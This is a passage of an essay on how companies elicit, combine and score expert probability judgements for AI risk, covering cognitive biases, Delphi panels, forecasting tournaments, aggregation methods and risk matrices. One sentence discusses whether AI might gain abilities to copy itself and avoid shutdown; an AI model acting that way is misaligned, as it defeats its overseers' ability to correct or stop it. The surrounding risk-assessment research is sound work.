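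Researchers can at least test which question formats work for rare events with known rates. In an interview, Karger describes a project led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov on forecasts of low and middling probabilities. He gives deaths from lightning and falling fridges as examples of risks that researchers can use to check the answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Applying such results to AI requires assuming that the format that works best for known risks also works best for unprecedented ones.

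### Anchors, details and subdivisions

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by having people watch a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65, even though the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question.

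The Institute's follow-up comes closest to testing anchoring on an AI question, since respondents' answers followed the lowest number on the list. But a list of true probabilities carries some information, and a person who learns how rare a "1 in 300,000" event is may be right to revise a careless estimate of 2%. Davies and Roy-Stang's proposed experiment on forecast dates would be closer to the original wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which the number carried no information about the answer.

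The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman found that professionals make it too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was about 0.5% for the combination and 0.1% for the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

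Risk scenarios have the same weakness. The vivid scenario "Criminals use the model to attack a software supplier over a holiday weekend and shut down three hospitals" must be less likely than "an attack shuts down three hospitals". Yet an expert who sees only the first may well give it a higher probability than another expert gives the second. The AI surveys described above do not test this, and Davies and Roy-Stang's question about Meta and AGI is still a proposal.

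Unpacking an event into named parts has a similar effect for a different reason. When Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. The event is the same, but naming its parts brings more of it to mind. Splitting a branch of the car tree had much the same effect.

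AI Impacts' occupation question is a partial test of unpacking, because respondents considered particular jobs before they estimated when all jobs would be automated. The jobs were obstacles to full automation, so unpacking would make it seem further away, and respondents did give later dates in this version than in the other. The two versions also differ in other ways, so we can't draw a firmer conclusion.

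Subdividing an event can also make it seem less likely. Psychologists have found that people who learn the small probability of each route to an outcome may judge the outcome itself less probable, an error called the unlikelihood effect. A later reanalysis traced much of the effect to a few people who gave extremely low answers and did not realise what the routes added up to. If an assessor lists ten ways of losing control over a model, naming them may raise experts' estimates of the overall risk, but putting 2% next to each may lower some experts' estimates. It is safer to calculate the total than to ask experts to estimate it.

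### The dispute over three scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks the same group of experts about AI. One question described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, rather than giving the probability of each scenario.

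Forecasters in this area learn only slowly whether they were right, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and this unusual design is meant to solve that problem. Nobody can directly measure "the general level of AI progress", but the Institute can count a vote in 2030 and reward the people who predicted the result well.

A critic objected in an online discussion that the slow scenario was already ambitious. The panel had no option for less progress, and the word "slow" might lead people to see the capabilities it described as the minimum to expect. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could choose the slow scenario. The question also warned them that reasonable people might disagree with its descriptions. The author added that some people had made the opposite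 complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. The team had tried a version with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey makes answers worse. Other LEAP questions covered the extremes.

This reply is fair as regards the panellists, but it does not help readers of the results, because a vote for the slow scenario could come from someone who expects household robots or from someone who expects almost no progress. A fourth option, "less than this", would have separated them. The Institute also did not compare different names for the scenarios in the published question, so the effect of the word "slow" is unknown. The author said that LEAP was testing framing and would publish more about the tests.

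The critic also objected, more convincingly, that the Institute had reported the average expert as seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question asked for a share of votes. Suppose one panellist is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 30%, the second by averaging the two possibilities. But the second sees a 30% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the first sees none.

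The author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that using a group's later judgement as the outcome of a forecast is an established research method. By early December 2025, however, the Institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that events most closely match the rapid scenario. The figure is the same, but the report no longer presents it as a measure of something the panel was not asked about. A company could make the same mistake if it asked how many colleagues would call a risk "high" and reported the answer as the probability of harm.

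### How to write the question

A good question describes an event that an outsider could later check and leaves out any detail that is not part of that event. "The model causes serious harm to hospitals" is too vague. "Within a year of release, an attacker who used the model disrupts patient care at one or more hospitals for at least 24 hours" is better, although the team must still say what would count as evidence that the attacker used the model. Once the question is drafted, it helps to ask two or three people who will not be on the panel to explain it in their own words, because respondents may read "feasible" as "in use" whatever the instructions say.

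The next step is to write the question in two formats that ask for the same thing. For a rare event, one version could ask for a percentage and allow decimals, and the other could ask for "1 in X". If the team uses reference events, both versions should list the same ones in the matching format, including some that are much less likely than any answer the team expects. For a question about timing, one version could give fixed years and ask for probabilities, and the other could give fixed probabilities and ask for years. Everything else should be identical, including the instructions and the preceding questions.

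The team should assign the question formats at random. A company's panel may have only ten members, and with five in each group, one unusual person can create a gap or hide one. If all five answers in one format are higher than all five in the other, luck is unlikely to be the reason, since only 2 of the 252 ways of dividing ten people into two groups of five would separate the answers so completely. A less clear pattern is weak evidence of a difference. The team can learn more from a small panel if everyone answers both versions some days apart, in random order, though some people will remember their first answer and repeat it. The team can also include a few questions about rare events with known rates to see whether this panel is more accurate in one format.

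A risk assessment should report the wording of the question and the results from both formats. Suppose half the panel answers in percentages and gives a median of 4%, while the other half answers in a "1 in X" format and gives a median of 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The company has decided to delay release if the risk is above 1%. The average of the two medians is 2.25%, which suggests a delay, but the panel's answers don't settle the question because the median for one half is below the limit. The assessment should record the result as "0.5% to 4%, depending on the format" and show the spread between individual experts separately. The company can look for evidence that would narrow the range, such as a more realistic test of the model, or decide in advance to act on the higher figure whenever the two medians fall on different sides of its limit.

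## Choosing experts and combining their judgements

People give different answers even to a carefully worded question, so a company has to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Asking several people is usually better than asking one, because averaging their answers reduces the noise. If five assessors make unrelated errors of about the same size, the error in their average will typically be less than half as large as one person's.

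Experts' errors about AI risk are probably related. If each expert's error has the same variance and the correlation between any two errors is 0.3 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical), the variance of the average error of n experts is 0.3 + 0.7/n times that of a single expert. This is 0.37 for ten experts and 0.307 for a hundred. The average of a hundred such experts is therefore only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones (1 ÷ 0.307), and adding a thousand more would hardly help. Finding a few people who are likely to be wrong for different reasons would help more.

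Experts share errors partly because they share sources. If all five panellists in the hospital example have read the same report on the model's practice break-ins, a flaw in that report will distort all five estimates. People also move towards one another's answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed this in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density. When the students could see other people's estimates, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group was no more accurate. Status makes this worse in a company, where junior staff may be reluctant to contradict the head of safety.

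Self-selection can also bias a panel, because people who agree to spend hours estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline.

### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another's reasons without meeting. In the hospital example, an organiser would ask each panellist how likely it is that an attacker will use the model to disrupt patient care. Each panellist would answer alone and explain their reasoning.

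The organiser then removes the names and sends everyone all the answers and reasons. Suppose four panellists gave between 1% and 3%, and the fifth gave 20% because most hospitals in one region depend on the same software supplier. She might have kept quiet in a meeting once she heard the other figures, but in a Delphi study her colleagues read her argument without knowing whether it came from a director or a new recruit.

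Everyone then answers again in private. Two people who had not known about the supplier might raise their estimates to 6%, while the fifth panellist might lower theirs to 12% after reading that the supplier keeps offline backups. The organiser repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing, and reports the final answers with the reasons for any remaining disagreement.

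A panel that ends in agreement is not necessarily right. In an early application, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two, but nobody could check either set. Anonymity protects panellists from their colleagues' disapproval, but it does not remove conflicts of interest such as owning shares in the company.

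### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The first round was in September 2025, and the experts could revise their answers in October and November after seeing charts of the panel's ratings and other people's comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

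For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

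| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore have been thinking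 mostly of expensive cybercrime.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". Experts who expected a loss of $50 billion, for example, had to choose between two levels that didn't fit.

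They also warn that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% probability should occur. The 10% line was only a convenient way to compare the risks, and a small change in the scale could move a risk across it. Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures as if they were independent, because the same event could count under several headings. Doing so would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, a probability the experts did not estimate.

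The choice of experts matters too. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People may choose a field because they worry about it, or come to worry after years of studying it. The order changed when all 272 experts could name their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth by severity among those who rated it. Some experts had nominated themselves for the study, and of all the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

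Two details of the procedure could have affected the later rounds. To save time, the organisers filled in each expert's previous answers, which made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it. Experts could read the raw comments on severity, but an AI-written summary appeared above them. If the summary gave too much weight to one argument, it could have influenced the whole panel in the same direction.

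### Whether the five levels raised the top one

The five-level scale itself may also be a problem. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen published five studies of what they called partition dependence, in which people's probability estimates depend on how the organiser divides up the possible outcomes. They proposed that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen argued that it also helps explain the car example, where people spread the probability of the missing causes over the branches they could see.

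With five levels, an equal share is 20%. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of catastrophe is 1% but moves only 70% of the way from 20% to that belief. She will write 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7%. If she moves halfway, she will write 10.5%. An expert panel could therefore report a chance of catastrophe above 10% even though its members believe catastrophe is very unlikely.

This is an inference, because Saeri and colleagues did not test for partition dependence. The effect may also have been limited. The experts were rating risks in their own fields, and their averages fell well below 20% in the scenario with safeguards, so they were not just dividing the points equally. Some may simply believe that a $100 billion loss is likely.

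The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. Under the 70% rule, beliefs of 1% and 5% would become 6.7% and 9.5%. The second risk would still rank higher, but it would look about 1.4 times as likely as the first instead of five times. A future study could measure the effect by splitting the top level in two, for example at 100 million deaths, for half of the experts. If their combined estimate for the two new levels is higher than the other experts' estimate for the single level, the scale is inflating the estimate.

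### Two attempts to change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried more intensive ways of getting people to learn from one another. One was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity and ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they saw another team's work. The Institute offered money both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

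According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert's final estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the median superforecaster's was 9%. The threshold for catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, far higher than in the Delphi study. The two groups differed most on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

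In a later online discussion, some participants suggested reasons why forecasts had moved so little. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comments suited such complex arguments, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusual.

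The Institute's next project, an adversarial collaboration, addressed some of these problems by using fewer people and adding video calls. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and usually agree beforehand on what evidence would settle the matter. The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

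Eleven of the participants were sceptical of AI risk, and nine of those were superforecasters. The other 11 were concerned experts whom the Institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. Their estimates therefore reflect the views of committed believers in the risk, and are much higher than the typical expert's estimate in the tournament. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

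| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptical group's. Many participants also told the Forecasting Research Institute that arguments from the project were not why they had changed their estimates.

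Such small movements may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in general. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many felt they had come to understand the problem better without giving up their original theory. People who have thought about a question for years have already heard most of the arguments, so a few more weeks of debate may add little.

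### Why the gap remained

One possible explanation is that the two sides did not listen to each other or were poorly chosen. The Institute found moderate evidence against this, because both groups worked for many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well.

They might also have had different expectations about the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, so most of the disagreement was about something else.

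The two groups' longer-term expectations explain more of their disagreement. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

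These dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The groups also disagreed about how much to trust an argument with many steps. One reader of the results suspected that people who believe they are working to save humanity may be too attached to such arguments. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects continuity, so the difference need not show a bias.

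In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a more psychological explanation for the tournament's results: participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in 2045 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024. However, the worried participants also overestimated how much risk other people saw, which a sincere belief in late danger does not explain.

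Evidence from outside forecasting supports the idea that the two sides understand the world differently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers used several language models to break the arguments into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral claims. They traced the dispute over existential risk to causal beliefs about design and emergence, or roughly, whether engineers can determine how a complex system behaves or it will develop behaviour that nobody designed. They found little disagreement about moral values.

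This fits the Institute's finding that its two groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. But podcast guests are public figures speaking to an audience, and the reasons they give may not be why they hold their views. The best-supported explanation is that the groups have different general beliefs about how the world changes. The evidence for biased reasoning is more indirect. A company whose panel disagrees in this way should not expect another meeting or round of questions to resolve it.

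### Experts or superforecasters

If the two groups still disagree after discussion, a company has to decide how much weight to give each. Domain experts know how the harm could happen. In the hospital example, a security researcher knows how attackers move through a network, which software hospitals have failed to update and what the practice break-ins left out. Saeri and colleagues chose experts because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. But experts may have built their careers on a risk being important or a product succeeding, and most have never had their forecasts scored.

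Superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts. They are used to starting from how often similar events have happened, and they usually have less at stake in the answer. But they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and they may miss a technical change that makes the past a poor guide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions out of the tournament's 172. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between the groups of participants were not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

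The two groups did differ on particular subjects. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

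Experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but they still underestimated its progress. In 2026, the Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. A company that asks experts when a model will acquire a dangerous skill should allow for the skill arriving earlier than they say. Their estimates of harm are not necessarily too low as well, because harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and governments do.

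### What a good record can show

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about these risks, assessors could have trusted their view.

Part of the problem is that rare events provide little feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and the first is right. There is still a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the disasters happens and the second forecaster gets the better score. Even then, the evidence for the second forecaster is weak, because seeing no disasters is only about 2.5 times as likely if she is right (90%) as if the first forecaster is (37%). For most real catastrophes, there are far fewer than 100 comparable cases.

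Short-term questions may also reward a different skill from the one needed to foresee a catastrophe. The no-change rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little change will do well on such questions but miss a rare break with the past, such as a catastrophe. Someone who always expects a break will have a poor record even if one eventually comes.

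A track record is still useful for the ordinary parts of an assessment. Past forecasts can show whether a panellist is good at estimating how quickly hospitals install security updates, or how many attacks a criminal group attempts in a year. Roger Cooke's classical model, from engineering risk analysis, is one formal way to use this information. The organiser includes some questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. The weights are useful only to the extent that these test questions resemble the real one.

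Since neither group has a clearly better record, there is a good case for including both and reporting their answers separately before combining them. If the security researchers say 10% and the superforecasters say 1%, a single figure of 4% would hide their disagreement, which is the company's most important finding.

### Turning five answers into one

A company with a limit on acceptable risk may still need a single number. Suppose five panellists put the chance of a serious hospital attack at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean estimate is 10.6%, and the median, or middle estimate, is 2%.

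A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The organiser multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.027. Converting this back into a probability (0.027 ÷ 1.027) gives about 2.7%. The table below shows how each method's result changes when one panellist moves to a more extreme answer.

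| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.6% | 2% | 2.7% |
| The highest rises to 80% | 18.6% | 2% | 3.8% |
| The lowest falls to 0.001% | 10.6% | 2% | 1.1% |

The mean makes sense if one of the five is right and the company has no idea which. The true figure then has a one in five chance of being 40%, which alone contributes 8 percentage points to the mean. The company would be unwise to ignore that possibility if the harm is very large. But the mean gives one alarmed or careless panellist a great deal of influence, while someone who thinks the risk is one in 100,000 has almost the same effect as someone who thinks it is one in 1,000.

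The median protects the result from a single extreme answer, whether it comes from a mistake or from someone trying to influence the decision. It is a good choice if the extreme answers are mostly errors. In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. However, those questions were short-term, and taking the median would also mean ignoring the one panellist who knew about the hospitals' shared supplier.

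The geometric mean of odds compares answers by their ratios, so for small probabilities a tenfold fall matters as much as a tenfold rise. This suits rare events, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% may reflect as much evidence as the difference between 1% and 10%. But the method assumes that panellists can tell such small numbers apart, which is doubtful given how much their answers depend on the format of the question. A single answer of 0% also reduces the combined estimate to zero, whatever the others say.

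All three methods give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which can be too cautious if people have different evidence. If five investigators each find a separate reason to think an attack is likely, and each says 70% based on that reason alone, someone who knew all five reasons might say 95%. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that forecasts of world events became more accurate when they averaged people's log odds and then moved the result further from 50%. If the members of a panel have all read the same evaluation report, this adjustment would count the same evidence several times.

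The choice of method also affects how to read the Delphi study, because its headline figures are means. If 80 out of 100 experts gave a risk a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 45%, the mean would be 10.6%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts did disagree sharply about how likely the catastrophic level was, so "at least 10%" may not be the typical expert's view.

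If the company in the hospital example has set its limit at 5%, it would stop the release if it used the mean and allow it if it used either of the other two methods. Someone who wants the product released could choose a method after seeing the answers and give a reasonable statistical argument for it. The company should therefore choose its method before it asks the question, and publish all five answers with the result. With losses this large, the mean is the safer default, provided someone first asks the panellist who said 40% to explain why.

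## Turning judgements into scores and risk models

After collecting its experts' answers, a company has to turn them into something a manager can act on. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, which the EU's Code accepts. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), a team estimates the likelihood and impact of each bad outcome, places the outcome in the matching cell and ranks the outcomes by score. Most companies then treat anything in the red cells as unacceptable.

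### When the matrix ranks risks backwards

A risk matrix is quick to fill in and easy to read, but it can put risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows this mathematically, and a matrix with four cells is enough to illustrate it. Suppose a company counts a likelihood as high if it is above 50% and a loss as high if it is above €10 million. It rates a risk as high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

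| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of patient records | 10% | €13 million | €1.3 million | Medium |
| Disruption of hospital billing | 40% | €7 million | €2.8 million | Low |

The company would deal with the theft first, although the expected loss from the disruption is more than twice as large. The matrix uses only the band each number falls in, so a 40% likelihood counts the same as 1%.

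Both of these risks belong to a series in which the likelihood falls by five percentage points for every extra €1 million of loss. Every risk in the series rated medium has an expected loss of at most €2.5 million, and every risk rated low has one of at least €2.5 million. Someone choosing between a medium and a low risk would pick the larger one half the time by tossing a coin, but almost never by following the matrix. Cox therefore warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when more severe risks are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common, because organisations work to make serious harms rare.

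Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on infections from donated blood, where severe infections were much rarer. The matrix ranked the real infections correctly and made an error only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections that followed the trend in the data. They concluded that the practical problem was limited, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. This is mild reassurance at best, because few of the real infections rated above low, so there were few opportunities for error. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

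Categories without an upper limit cause a similar problem. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. If an AI company's top level of impact were "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident that killed 2,000 people would get the same impact score as one that killed two million.

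### Measuring how much raters disagree

Two people may also put the same risk in different cells. A noise audit measures such disagreement by having several people judge the same cases independently. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes one that Kahneman and colleagues ran in two organisations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them, without knowing that the study was about consistency. The researchers paired employees at random and calculated the difference between their answers as a percentage of the pair's average. Answers of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by 50%. The results were 48% in one organisation and 60% in the other.

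Managers tend to expect far less disagreement between judgements than there is. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives guessed a median difference of 10%, whereas an audit of an insurance company found median differences of 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters.

An AI company could run an audit on past or invented hazards. But the percentage measure is a poor fit for small probabilities because it cannot exceed 200%. Estimates of 1% and 4% differ by 120%, and estimates of 0.01% and 4% differ by 199%. A ratio is clearer, since one estimate is 4 times the other in the first case and 400 times in the second.

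The type of disagreement between assessors matters as well as its size. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* separates level noise, in which some people are stricter than others across all cases, from pattern noise, in which people differ in how they react to particular cases. In a third type, occasion noise, the same person judges the same case differently at different times, so an audit has to repeat some cases to detect it. Agreed examples of each rating may reduce level noise, but they will probably do less to reduce pattern noise if, for example, one assessor worries more about cyberattacks and another about manipulation.

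Two studies of AI harms measured disagreement in much the same way. *Farsight* (2024) describes a test of a tool that helps developers think of harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated 989 harms that participants had written or selected, with three people rating each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

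In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each rating and practised together for 90 minutes. Even so, real differences between the responses explained only about 16% of the variation in their ratings of how likely harm was, and 19% for its severity. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on attention deficit disorder.

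Jafari and colleagues argue that these differences are not noise. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their standards. One rated almost every response poorly on how well it acknowledged the chatbot's limits, because few responses reminded the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help. More practice would not necessarily resolve this kind of disagreement, and an average would represent neither view. A company should therefore ask raters for their reasons before treating a gap between their ratings as error.

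The study is small, and its figures for harm are hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best rating but later treat high ratings on the harm scales as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who averaged above 4.7 on both scales found the responses nearly harmless or very dangerous. If most ratings were close to one end of the scale, the measure of agreement would also be low even when the psychiatrists differed only slightly.

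The psychiatrists' ratings of likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists may have been recording one general impression of danger twice. In that case, the second axis of the matrix adds little information.

Raters may agree more when they score something they can inspect. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used the documents and code of AI systems to rate the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the 30 items and were within one level on 97%. They disagreed mostly about controls that the documents described but that they could not see in operation. Two people rating 30 items is weak evidence, and the strength of a control is easier to judge than the likelihood of a catastrophe.

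### Replacing two scores with 64 factors

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole assessment, breaking likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that an assessor can document or verify. The framework is mainly for organisations outside the technology industry that use AI, and its list of risks is illustrative.

Murphy and Matthews build each factor by asking whether a feature of the system or the organisation makes harm more likely or more severe. They split features that do both into separate factors. For example, a system's complexity becomes "model complexity level", which counts towards likelihood, and "system autonomy level", which counts towards impact. They sort the factors into seven categories, such as data risks and third-party risks. An assessor checks whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application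 is new, how diverse the affected people are and how often incidents of unfair treatment have happened before, instead of estimating the chance that the system will treat people unfairly.

The scoring rule starts each rating at 1 and adds a point for each relevant factor, up to a maximum of 5. If an AI system holds very sensitive and valuable data about a large number of users, three impact factors apply, so the impact of a leak is at least 4. The assessor can then calculate the risk as likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5). With a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and controls rated 2, the risk is 3 × 4 × 0.6 = 7.2.

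Murphy and Matthews expect this procedure to counter three biases. A fixed list should reduce availability bias, because assessors have to consider factors that would not otherwise have come to mind. Separate questions should weaken anchoring on a first impression that the system is safe. Optimism should have less effect if assessors must record whatever increases the risk. The written record also lets a reviewer challenge a convenient answer.

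These predictions are reasonable, but Murphy and Matthews report no test of them and write that the framework still needs validation in real organisations. A first test would take little effort. Half of a group of assessors could rate a set of systems using the factors, while the other half rated the same systems without them. A noise audit would then show which half agreed more with each other. Finding out whether the scores predict incidents would take longer.

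The scores also depend a good deal on judgement. Someone chose the 64 factors, and someone has to decide how many users are "a large number" and whether each factor is relevant. An assessor who wants a low score can argue that a factor is irrelevant. Each factor adds one point however important it is, and factors that tend to occur together, such as sensitive data and valuable data, can count the same danger twice. Murphy and Matthews let organisations weight factors that only partly apply, and ideally they would have subject experts set the ratings, using the factors as support.

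A scoring model with crude weights can still be useful. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple sums of scores can predict better than intuition, provided that someone has checked the predictions against actual outcomes. Nobody has yet done this for the 64 factors.

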